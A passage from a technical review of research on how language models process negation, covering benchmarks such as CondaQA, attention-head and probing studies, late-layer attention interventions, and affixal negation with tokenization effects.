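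| Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. | She is very happy to ___. | Usually repeats "smoke" |

The last two rows are controls. A model that switches to another verb whenever "not" appears would pass the second and third rows but fail the fourth. A model that switches after any added word would also fail the fifth.

BERT-large did reasonably well on the main test but failed the controls, so its success in the earlier experiment probably didn't come from understanding negation. BERT-base mostly ignored the negation. Of the four models tested, only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should, and its top guess was still the forbidden verb in many cases. Some encoders do respond to negation when the context is clear, as Gubelmann and Handschuh claimed, but fewer than their results suggested.

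### CondaQA and group consistency

Questions about a passage avoid the gap-filling problem because the tester can write them to have one right answer. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) contains 14,182 such questions about Wikipedia passages, with over 200 different negation cues. The questions are about what follows from the negated statement. In one passage, for example, *unprocessed* palm oil is deep red because it is rich in carotene, and the question is whether shoppers who want carotene should choose palm oil by its colour.

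Crowdworkers rewrote each passage in three ways and answered the same questions again for each version:

- A *paraphrase edit* keeps the meaning, such as replacing "an uncommon form" of tetanus with "a rare form".
- A *scope edit* changes what the negation applies to. In a passage about a ban on both selling and transporting alcohol, the edited version makes only the sales illegal.
- An *affirmative edit* replaces the negated statement with a positive one.

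Group consistency is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. It is much stricter than accuracy, which gives credit for each answer separately. Scope edits changed the right answer to 70.6% of questions, and affirmative edits changed it for 77.7%. If paraphrases never change the right answer, a model that answers every question about the original passage correctly but ignores all edits would score 100% on the original and paraphrased passages, 29.4% on the scope edits and 22.3% on the affirmative edits. Its average accuracy would be 63%, but its group consistency couldn't exceed 22.3%.

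| | Accuracy | Group consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "No" | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 46.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 52.4% | 5.2% |
| InstructGPT, with examples and written reasoning | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 42.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

BERT-large did no better than a program that always answers "No". In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) got similar baseline scores for BERT-large, with 48.5% accuracy and 3.6% consistency.

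Even UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the best model Ravichander and colleagues tested, often kept its answer when it shouldn't have. In 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changed the right answer, the model changed its prediction only 43.5% of the time. For scope edits, among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was right about the edited passage 91% of the time when the answer stayed the same, but only 63% when the answer changed.

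These results are from 2022, and all the models in the table are now old. But the questions and passages were ordinary, so odd wording can't explain the failures.

### Current models

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their benchmark pairs questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" It has 105,048 pairs from six existing datasets. Two of the datasets test general facts, two test reasoning about invented worlds, and two contain questions about images. The negated questions use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

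The answer change rate is the share of questions a model answered correctly without negation for which it gave a different answer to the negated version. The text-only averages below for the multimodal models are calculated from the results for each dataset, because two of the models can't process images.

| Model | Answer change rate, all six datasets | Answer change rate, four text datasets | Accuracy on plain questions |
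|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 42.4% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% | 39.1% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3-7B | – | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | – | 28.9% | 39.3% |

The models repeated their original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. When they changed it, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones. But on the text datasets, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer less often than OLMo 3-7B, a small open model that was much less accurate on plain questions.

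These comparisons are approximate because each model's rate covers only the questions it got right. A more accurate model is therefore also tested on negated versions of harder questions, where negation may be easier or more difficult to handle.

The marking was probably reliable, although GPT-5.6 Luna, which did the marking, was also one of the models tested. Three of the researchers marked a sample of Gemma 3-12B's answers, and their majority decision on whether it had repeated its answer matched GPT-5.6 Luna's 98% of the time.

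However, a changed answer isn't always correct. If a footballer later became a coach, a model that switches from "footballer" to "coach" when asked what his occupation is *not* has changed its answer but is still wrong. Yoon and colleagues prevented this in one of the datasets by keeping only questions with a single right answer. Where such errors occur, the models perform worse than the table suggests.

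Memorisation of well-known facts can't be the whole explanation for these failures. Models also repeated their answers often in the two datasets about invented worlds, where they can't have memorised the answers. On one of these datasets, no model changed its answer more than 43% of the time. Memorisation was a common explanation for the results with BERT, on the reasoning that a model answers "Madrid" because it has so often seen "Madrid" next to "capital of Spain".

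#### Confidence and favourite answers

For the six open models, Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. On average, models that were more confident in their original answer repeated it more often after "not" was added, though the strength and shape of this trend varied between models. This is unfortunate, since a model that is confident Spain's capital is Madrid should also be confident that Madrid is the answer to avoid when the question is negated.

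One plausible reason models keep their answer is that adding "not" lowers its score by too little to erase a large lead. That would fit the score shifts reported in *How Language Models Process Negation*.

Models also have default answers to negated questions. If a model tends to say "Paris" whenever it is asked which city is not a country's capital, it will be right about Spain and wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset, the answer change rate was lower when the default was also the original answer. In one comparison, Gemma 3-12B's rate was 34.2% in these cases and 53.2% in the others. Some of the successes may therefore come more from the default than from working out what the question excludes.

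### Misunderstanding or a suspected typo?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a person who received this question might assume it contained a typo. Changing one letter gives "What is *now* the capital of Spain?", whose answer is Madrid. A model that has learned to ignore typos could treat "not" as an error too, in which case repeating "Madrid" would be a sensible guess about what the user meant.

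The benchmark doesn't exclude such questions. Yoon and colleagues had a model check each negated question for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation, and told it to ignore whether the question sounded natural. The model rejected 17% of the questions, mostly because "never" adds a meaning about time.

Models may keep their answer because they treat the added "not" as a typo, but the benchmark results don't test this hypothesis directly. The link between a model's confidence and keeping its answer fits the hypothesis, because the more obvious the answer to the question without "not", the more likely the user meant to ask that question. But the link fits equally well with models responding only weakly to negation.

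The hypothesis that models treat "not" as a typo is harder to reconcile with their favouring certain answers. A typo is no more likely in a question about France than in one about Spain, so a model that treats "not" as a typo should repeat "Paris" about as often as "Madrid". This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the answers a model favours may also be the ones it is most confident in.

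Odd wording could also cause errors even if the model does not treat the negation as a typo. *Pragmatic reasoning in context*, by Portele, Boila and colleagues, suggests that people process negation more easily in contexts that call for it, and BERT did better on Ettinger's natural sentences.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would compare "not" with "by no means", because "not" could be a slip for "now" but "by no means" is unlikely to be typed by accident. If models keep their answer because they treat "not" as a typo, they should change it much more often after "by no means". The second would add a reason for the question to the prompt, for example that the user is writing a quiz and needs a wrong option for the capital of Spain. If models still answered "Madrid", neither a suspected typo nor the oddness of the question would be a good explanation.

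## How attention and later layers process negation

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may have failed to process the "not", or it may have processed it and still scored "Madrid" highest. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have examined attention heads and internal vectors to find out which happens. In the decoders they have measured most carefully, negation nearly always moves the scores in the right direction, but often by too little to change the answer.

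### Attention to "not" in encoders

The scope of a negation cue is the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I looked everywhere, but Sam did not find the keys", the scope of "not" covers Sam finding the keys but not the looking. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT’s attention change when you fine-tune?*, tested whether attention heads track this scope.

Zhao and Bethard hypothesized that in some heads, words inside the scope of a negation attend to the negation cue more than to any other word, while words outside it attend mostly to something else. Each head can then serve as a classifier that needs no training, counting a word as inside the scope if its largest attention weight falls on the cue. They compared the results with hand-labelled sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories.

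| Rule or head | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put every word in the scope | 34.0 | 100 | 50.7 |
| Put only the word after the cue in the scope | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Average BERT-base head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best BERT-base head | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The best head's F1 is only slightly above that of the trivial rule in the first row. But 76% of the words it picked were in the scope, so it does distinguish them from other words to some extent. The same head was also the best on a set of product, book and film reviews, so its result is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for the other three models, because the best heads of BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large had F1 scores of 41.0, 31.1 and 32.3, all below that of the trivial rule.

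Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned the models to mark negation scope. If the models rely on this attention pattern, training on scope should strengthen it. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies to give each word a fixed, arbitrary label unrelated to negation. The F1 of BERT-base's best head rose from 53.8 to 67.7 after training on scope but was 53.1 after the control task.

In BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, however, the heads improved no more than they did with the control task, even though BERT-large marked scope better than BERT-base (F1 of 95.1 against 92.8). The larger models must therefore find the scope largely by other means. Zhao and Bethard didn't remove any heads, so even for the smaller models we don't know whether the predictions depend on this attention.

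### Traces of "not" in other words

Information about "not" also reaches the vectors of the words around it. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023) trained probes to predict from the vector of a single word, such as "keys", whether its sentence contained "not". With vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, the probes were right 72–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

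Accuracy fell with distance from "not", and words inside its scope are usually closer to it, so Kletz and colleagues compared words at the same distance. Those inside the scope still gave more accurate predictions, but only by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points on average.

They ran a similar test with words such as "any" and "some". English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books", so the choice between "any" and "some" depends on the negation. They hid the word and trained probes to predict which kind it was. Vectors from inside the negation's scope again worked better, though how much better varied between models.

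A control experiment weakens the case that these vectors represent scope. Words that negate nothing were also easier to detect from a word in the same clause than from one outside it. The scope of "not" usually coincides with a clause, so a model that tracks only clause boundaries would produce much the same results. A better test would use sentences in which the scope does not always match the clause. For example, "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there" can mean that Kim stayed away because of Bob, or that Kim went for some other reason. The scope of "not" includes the clause about Bob only in the second reading.

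#### Can a function negate a vector?

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, asked whether BERT-large represents negation the same way for every verb. They trained a small network, the Negator, to turn the vector for "buy" in "Sam will buy a new car" into the vector for "buy" in "Sam will not buy a new car". They trained a second network, the Affirmator, to do the reverse. They tested both on verbs absent from the training pairs.

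BERT's top prediction from the Negator's output matched its top prediction from the real negated vector 81.5% of the time. A probe that was about 96% accurate on real vectors classified 99.9% of the Negator's outputs as negated. The Negator evidently learned something about negation that carries over to new verbs.

The Negator also changed much more than the negation. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, averaged 0.79 between the Negator's output and the real negated vector. But the vectors of the same verb in the plain and negated sentences had a similarity of 0.96, so by this measure the unchanged vector was closer to the target than the Negator's output.

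In logic, negating a sentence twice restores its original meaning. When Kletz and colleagues applied the Negator to verbs that were already negated, the probe still classified 99.9% of the results as negated. They conclude that BERT's vectors represent negation incompletely, because a second negation can strengthen the first but doesn't cancel it. A simpler explanation is that the Negator was trained only to push plain verbs towards "negated", so it never learned to push negated verbs back. Training one network in both directions would be a fairer test of whether a single operation can both add and remove negation.

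### Removing heads from GPT-2

Probes show what information a vector contains, but not whether the model uses it. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for causes by patching and removing attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. They built 12,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences, but used only 1,340 of them, all about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump"), for these interventions.

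Their score compares the probability of the same target word t after the plain text a and the negated text n:

score = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 20% after "The capital of France is" and 2% after "The capital of France is not". The score is then log(0.20 / 0.02), or about 2.3. Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure, although the probability of "Paris" should fall after "not". They report a 100% failure rate for sentences about capitals, with an average score of 2.04. By the definition above, "not" made the target word about eight times less likely on average, which is closer to a success.

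Patching had the largest effects in layers 4 to 6 of 12, especially for one head in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Setting the most influential heads to zero raised the score, while removing random heads had little effect. Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that the influential heads process negation, but the higher score isn't enough to show this because they removed the heads only while the model processed the negated sentence. Removing any head that helps predict "jump", with or without a negation, from that run alone would also raise the score.

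Copying in the heads' outputs from the plain sentence raised the score further. If the heads carried the difference between the two sentences, this should have lowered the score, since a complete copy of the plain run would bring it to zero. On an outside set of 360 pairs, removing the heads *lowered* the score, but only from 0.762 to 0.755. The experiments identify heads that affect the prediction of the target word, but they are poor evidence that GPT-2 has a circuit for negation.

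### Scores that move correctly while the answer stays wrong

*How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhou and colleagues, has a better measure, because it compares two answers and not just one. The paper uses 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings, such as:

- *An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a* (for example, "frog")
- *An animal that is not an amphibian is a* (for example, "dog")

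The two prompts are identical except that one has "indeed" where the other has "not". Zhou and colleagues gave both to six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. These models are decoders without the later training that turns them into assistants.

Call the plain prompt P₊ and its right answer y₊, and the negated prompt P₋ and its right answer y₋. The lead of the negated answer is its logit minus the logit of the plain answer:

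D(P) = logit of y₋ − logit of y₊

The model is right about the plain prompt if D(P₊) < 0 and right about the negated one if D(P₋) > 0. Sensitivity to negation is the share of pairs for which

D(P₋) > D(P₊)

This condition requires the lead to move towards the negated answer, but not to pass zero. For example, take these invented logits:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| … is indeed an amphibian is a | 14 | 9 | −5 |
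| … is not an amphibian is a | 12 | 11 | −1 |

The ratio between two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. "Frog" is therefore e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as "dog" after the plain prompt, but only about 2.7 times as likely after the negated one. Negation shifts the difference by 4 in the right direction, but "frog" started with a lead of 5, so the model still assigns the wrong answer a higher probability.

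All six models often behaved like this. The last column of the next table gives accuracy on negated prompts after the later-layer intervention described below. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
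| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Negation reversed Llama 3.1's preference in nearly half of the pairs, although its 50.5% accuracy on the negated prompts looks like guessing between two answers. The model preferred the plain answer after 95.2% of the plain prompts, so if it had ignored "not", it would have been right about only 4.8% of the negated ones.

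This is stronger evidence than the sensitivity figures, because uncertainty alone would not put "dog" ahead. The sensitivity figures are easy to score well on, since a shift from −5 to −4.99 counts as much as a shift from −5 to 3. If "not" merely made a model less certain about everything, the lead of "frog" would shrink and the pair would count as a success. Zhou and colleagues checked that randomly chosen pairs of answers don't show the same average shift, but a general loss of certainty could pass this check, because random pairs have no consistent favourite whose lead would shrink.

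The choice of answers doesn't explain the results either. With several right answers for each prompt, accuracy was 52.8–64.2% on negated prompts and 88.7–97.4% on plain ones. A suspected typo is also an unlikely explanation, because "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is ordinary English.

### Late attention restores the wrong answer

Negation reliably changes the scores, so something else must keep the wrong answer ahead. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the middle and later layers, using an intervention they call Attention Sink. From a chosen layer onwards, a token can attend only to itself and to the marker that begins the text, which carries almost no information. The final "a" in the prompt then keeps the information from earlier layers but receives no more from "amphibian".

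The restriction is fairly mild, because 64–80% of the last token's attention already went to these two positions in the unmodified models. Deleting a head's output could disturb the model more.

Restricting the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models, to between 64.2% and 68.7%. The gain was largest for Mistral, at 20.7 points. The best layer to start the restriction was always past the middle of the model, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and layer 28 of 36 in Qwen3. Accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to normal with these starting layers, so the restriction didn't simply push every answer towards "dog".

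These are the best results from trying every layer, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the layer. The true gains are therefore probably somewhat smaller, which matters most for the two Qwen models, whose gains were only about 8 points. Choosing the best layer is unlikely to explain gains of 15 to 20 points by itself, though. Late attention does harm performance on these prompts, but it can't be the only problem, because the models still got about a third of them wrong.

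Skipping the later layers entirely, by applying the logit lens to a middle layer, helped less, with accuracy reaching only 53.6–61.6%. The later layers apparently also do some useful computation, and removing only their attention preserves the feed-forward part of it.

Restricting a few layers of Llama 3.1 at a time sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts around layer 14, raised it around layer 17, and made little difference in the last layers. A model can thus have attention heads that apply the negation and, only a few layers later, *shortcut heads*, as Zhou and colleagues call them, that promote "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian".

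The shortcuts seem to develop early in training. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50%, so the drop suggests that the model learned the link between "amphibian" and "frog" before it learned how "not" changes the answer.

### Constructing a meaning for "not Y"

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. It could start with all animals and push down the amphibians, which is suppression. Or it could first form a representation of "not an amphibian" and use this to raise the scores of other animals, which is construction. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and argue that construction matters more. Their account has four steps:

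1. Early attention copies information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase. In Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from that token's vector at layer 4 whether the phrase was negated.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries information about the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Blocking this attention, or replacing its output with the output from the plain prompt, made correct answers turn wrong.
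3. The output of this attention promotes words that fit "not Y". For "not gas" it promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". It also pushed down some words related to Y.
4. Later feed-forward layers turn these concepts into specific answers.

Interventions support the second step, but the evidence for construction in the third comes mainly from interpreting the tokens that attention promotes or suppresses. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output of nine middle layers. They then used another language model to check whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens related to "not Y", and whether any of the ten lowest-scoring tokens related to Y. There was a match among the highest-scoring tokens for over 80% of the prompts and among the lowest-scoring tokens for over 30%.

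That comparison is biased toward construction because far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes a chance match among the promoted tokens more likely. One match in any of nine layers was enough, and some matches were loose. For example, the instructions accepted "Remaining" for "not biodegradable" because it could refer to something that doesn't decompose. The judge's success rate on plain prompts would show how many matches to expect without negation. Still, "solid" and "inland" are specific enough that they are unlikely to be chance matches.

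The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's output into a small number of active components, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But when they inspected about 20 prompts by hand, they found components that promoted suitable answers for only eight.

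### Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues describe a different process for questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often models kept their answer and analysed four open models in detail, mainly Gemma 3-12B. To find out how models handle negation successfully, they used only pairs in which the model had switched to a suitable alternative.

They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the alternative and original answers. If an intervention undoes 100% of negation's effect, the gap returns to its value for the plain question. In Gemma 3-12B, information about "not" reached words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, then the end of the prompt in layers 22 to 25. Patching the direct path from "not" to the end undid only 1.3% of the effect.

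Negation moved the vectors at the end of the prompt in similar directions for different questions. Yoon and colleagues averaged these shifts and subtracted the average from the vectors of negated prompts. If the average shift encodes the instruction to give another answer, subtracting it should make the model answer "Madrid" again. The table shows how often the model gave its original answer.

| Model | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
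|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |

The effect is large in the two Gemma models, small in Qwen and absent in Llama. The change in Llama was made at layer 24, which may have been too late. In another test, making the change at layer 14 and repeating it as the model wrote its answer undid 21% of negation's effect on the gap.

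According to Yoon and colleagues, this shared signal changes three things in the later layers:

- Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to words such as "Spain".
- Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which favours cities in general.
- Certain feed-forward neurons promote a favourite candidate, such as "Paris".

Researchers tested these components in Gemma 3-12B by resetting them to their values for the plain question. Five heads accounted for 21.4% of negation's effect on the gap and 256 neurons for 24.7%, compared with 2.1% for random heads and 0.1% for random neurons. Together, the five heads and 256 neurons accounted for 35.2%, so most of the effect must come from elsewhere or from components that can replace one another.

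Resetting the neurons raised the log-probability of the original answer, "Madrid", by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative, "Paris", by 2.47. The neurons therefore normally suppress "Madrid" more than they promote "Paris".

The candidate that the neurons promote depends on the type of answer but hardly on which answer the model should exclude. For questions about cities, the neurons promoted similar cities whatever the original answer was. This would explain why models do badly when the answer they rank highest is the one to exclude.

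### Why the two accounts differ

Both papers find promotion as well as suppression, and they agree on much of the path that information about "not" takes through the model. It first joins the phrase that "not" negates, then reaches the end of the prompt around the middle layers. Yoon and colleagues present their work as a closer look at promotion and suppression rather than a refutation. The papers disagree about which of the two matters more and whether the promoted answer depends on what "not" excludes.

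| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a | What is not the capital of Spain? |
| Excluded | A whole class | One answer |
| Models | Base versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Mainly the assistant version of Gemma 3-12B |
| Prompts used to find promotion and suppression | All negated prompts | Only those with a suitable new answer |
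| Main evidence for promotion and suppression | Words promoted or pushed down by attention | Changes in two answers' probabilities after an intervention |

The prompts probably explain a good deal. "Not a gas" has a natural meaning of its own, since most things that aren't gases are solids or liquids. But "not the capital of Spain" fits almost any other city, so the model has little meaning to construct, and a default answer is usually good enough.

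Some predictions that seem to show a model constructing the meaning of a negated phrase could instead be defaults. "Dog" is a good answer to "an animal that is not an amphibian", but the model may promote it whenever the prompt calls for an animal. Changing the excluded class while keeping the category fixed would test this. If a model also promotes "dog" after "An animal that is not a mammal is a", it is giving a default answer rather than computing what the phrase means. Words such as "inland" are harder to explain as defaults.

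The choice of models may matter too, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of the prompts. Both papers test Llama 3.1-8B, one as a base model and the other as an assistant. Yoon and colleagues' results for Llama are among their weakest, so their account may fit Gemma better. Nobody has yet given both sets of prompts to the same version of one model.

Zhou and colleagues' word counts also make construction easier to find, whereas Yoon and colleagues' tracking of two answers makes suppression easier to find. Zhou and colleagues count suppression only when a related word is among the ten lowest of the more than 100,000 entries in Llama's vocabulary. A layer could lower "frog" enough to change the answer without putting it near the bottom. Yoon and colleagues would detect that change because they measure the original answer directly. But they follow only one alternative per question,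 so they could miss a general rise in everything that fits "not Y".

#### Two explanations of failure

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late attention that competes with a working negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues say that the mechanism itself is too weak or favours the wrong answer. The two explanations could partly describe the same heads, because a head that keeps promoting the original answer after "not" is much like a shortcut head. In Gemma 3-12B, one head in layer 31 normally attends to words like "Spain" and supports original answers like "Madrid". When the model changed its answer, negation cut the head's attention to these words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the attention fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

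But this head can't explain many failures by itself. Restoring its normal contribution from words such as "Spain" undid less than 1% of negation's effect in the successful cases. When Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads contributed from these words in 606 failures, the model still repeated its answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling negation's effect on the 256 neurons lowered that rate to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%. In Gemma, strengthening the neurons helped far more than silencing the heads.

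Those figures are consistent with the larger gains from Attention Sink, which restricts every head in many layers rather than part of the output of five heads. The figures suggest that the harmful attention is spread over more heads than Yoon and colleagues selected.

It is also unclear why models repeat confident answers more often. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the models' heads retrieve such answers more strongly by measuring how much the selected heads supported the original answer in plain questions. None of the four models showed clearly stronger support in the cases that later failed, and Gemma 3-4B showed weaker support.

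## Negation made by a few characters: prefixes, suffixes and contractions

"Not" is a separate word, so attention heads can pick it out. In "unlikely", "careless" and "can't", the negation is part of a longer word, and the tokenizer may not separate it. Adding a negation this way can be as small an edit as a typo. Turning "likely" into "unlikely" takes two extra letters, and turning "typical" into "atypical" takes one.

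Each of these words is also much rarer than "not". In the Wikipedia sentences that Tan and Blanco collected, "not" accounts for 42% of the examples with single-word cues. There are 167 affixal cues, and the most common, "unable", accounts for only 10% of the affixal examples.

### Why spelling can't identify a negation

A rule that treats every initial "un" or "a" as a negation would wrongly include "uncle" and "attention". Tan and Blanco point out that "absence" also begins with "a" and expresses negation, but as a whole word rather than through a prefix. Checking whether the rest of the word is itself a word would exclude "uncle" and "attention", but not "deserve", which contains "serve", or "inflammable", which means the same as "flammable".

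Typos can also create words with a negative prefix. Swapping the first two letters of "nuclear" gives "unclear", and swapping the middle two letters of "united" gives "untied".

People compiled the lexicon of affixal negation used in *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024), but it still wrongly lists "uncle", "intense" and "increment" as negations. It contains 2,089 words listed as negations, such as "unintended", and 2,055 plain counterparts, such as "intended".

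### Does it matter how the tokenizer splits the word?

Truong and colleagues counted a tokenizer's split of a word as correct if the affix was one of the tokens. BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" correctly, into "anti", "clin" and "al". RoBERTa's produces "antic", "l" and "inal", which merges the prefix with a letter from the rest of the word. Llama 2's splits the prefix across "ant" and "ic".

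They then fine-tuned five models on 80% of the words to classify them as negated or plain, and tested them on the rest.

| Model | Affix kept as a token | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6% | 94.9% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 93.8% |
| XLNet | 70.7% | 93.2% |
| ALBERT | 73.7% | 94.5% |

BERT's tokenizer kept the affix least often, but BERT had the highest accuracy. One reason may be that the measure also counts unsplit words as wrongly split. If "unable" has its own token, the model can learn its meaning directly, without needing to see "un" separately.

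A classifier could do well on this task just by learning that words starting with "un" are usually negated, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the models understand the words. To test for this, Truong and colleagues collected 330 words that aren't negated but whose first or last token looks like a negative affix. A model that relied only on the affix would get all of them wrong. They prompted Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, instead of fine-tuning it, and it got 95.8% right. Most of its mistakes were on words such as "unidirectional", where the tokenizer had split "uni" after the "n".

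#### Adding a hyphen

Truong and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B, and gave all three models an explanation of negation and two examples. They then repeated the test with a hyphen between the affix and the rest of the word, as in "un-intended", which makes the tokenizer much more likely to separate them. The table shows accuracy on the negated words only.

| Model | Affix kept, normal spelling | Accuracy, normal spelling | Affix kept, hyphenated | Accuracy, hyphenated |
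|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 65.8% | 76.7% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% | 91.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 75.0% | 85.5% | 96.8% | 94.8% |

The gains, especially Llama's 19 points, suggest that segmentation matters for some models. But the hyphen also marks the affix, so it could help even if the tokens stayed the same.

Models can miss a negative affix even when the tokenizer separates it correctly. Truong and colleagues attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to made-up words, creating words such as "dis-roagly" and "auto-roagly". The tokenizers separated the affixes correctly, but the models recognised only 43–63% of the negative ones. They were right about at least 96% of the others, so they weren't treating every hyphen as a sign of negation. Most errors involved affixes such as "re-" and "para-", which are negative in some words but not in others, so "para-roagly"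 may not have a right answer.

Many of GPT-4's errors on the real words are debatable too. Of its 235 errors, including those on the plain words, about 70% involved annotation mistakes or words that express reversal, direction, insufficiency or wrongness, such as "detach", "downstairs", "underpay" and "malignant". Only 17% involved ordinary affixal negations such as "immortal".

Poor segmentation only weakly predicts poor understanding. Truong and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between segmentation and understanding, although correctly classified words were somewhat more likely to have a correctly separated affix.

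#### Effects on sentiment and question answering

Affixal negation did little harm in sentiment analysis. On one set of film reviews, the three prompted models were about as accurate on sentences with affixal negation as on those without it, and on another set they were more accurate on the sentences with it. Replacing words such as "uninteresting" with "not interesting" lowered accuracy slightly. But reviews usually contain other signs of the writer's opinion, so a model could misread "uninteresting" and still classify the sentence correctly.

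When given single words, the models often confused negation with negative sentiment. Flan-T5 and Llama 2 labelled many neutral words as negative. Some of GPT-4's errors in the negation test were on words with a positive meaning, such as "fearless".

CondaQA, the set of questions about negated statements in Wikipedia passages, should be harder to answer from other clues. BERT-large scored 47.0% on questions with affixal cues and 46.9% on those with single-word cues, according to Tan and Blanco. Both scores are no better than always answering "No", so they can't show which kind of cue BERT handles better. (Tan and Blanco also trained models on affixal cues, with larger gains than from training on "not" and other single-word cues.)

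### Typos and negations in the same sentences

The clearest comparison of typos with negations comes from HEROS, a dataset for testing sentence-embedding models. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and wrote six altered versions of each. For a sentence ending in "illegal", for example, four versions replaced that word with the typo "illiegal", the synonym "illegitimate", the antonym "legal" or a random word. The other two negated the sentence, each in a different place, or removed the "not" if the original already had one there.

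They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered sentences. In some models, even unrelated sentences have similar vectors, so they adjusted the scores:

adjusted similarity = (similarity − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

If an altered sentence has a similarity of 0.96 to the original and random pairs of sentences average 0.20, the adjusted similarity is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. An adjusted score of 0 means the two sentences are no more alike than an average random pair.

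The table shows some of the 60 models. "Inference pairs" are sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. The negation applies to the main verb.

| Model | Training data | Synonym | Typo | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | Questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.879 | 0.947 |
| MPNet | Paraphrases and inference pairs | 0.934 | 0.848 | 0.707 |
| MPNet | 32 datasets of many kinds | 0.923 | 0.850 | 0.897 |
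| SimCSE (BERT-base) | Unlabelled text | 0.906 | 0.801 | 0.915 |
| SimCSE (BERT-base) | The same, then inference pairs | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.778 |
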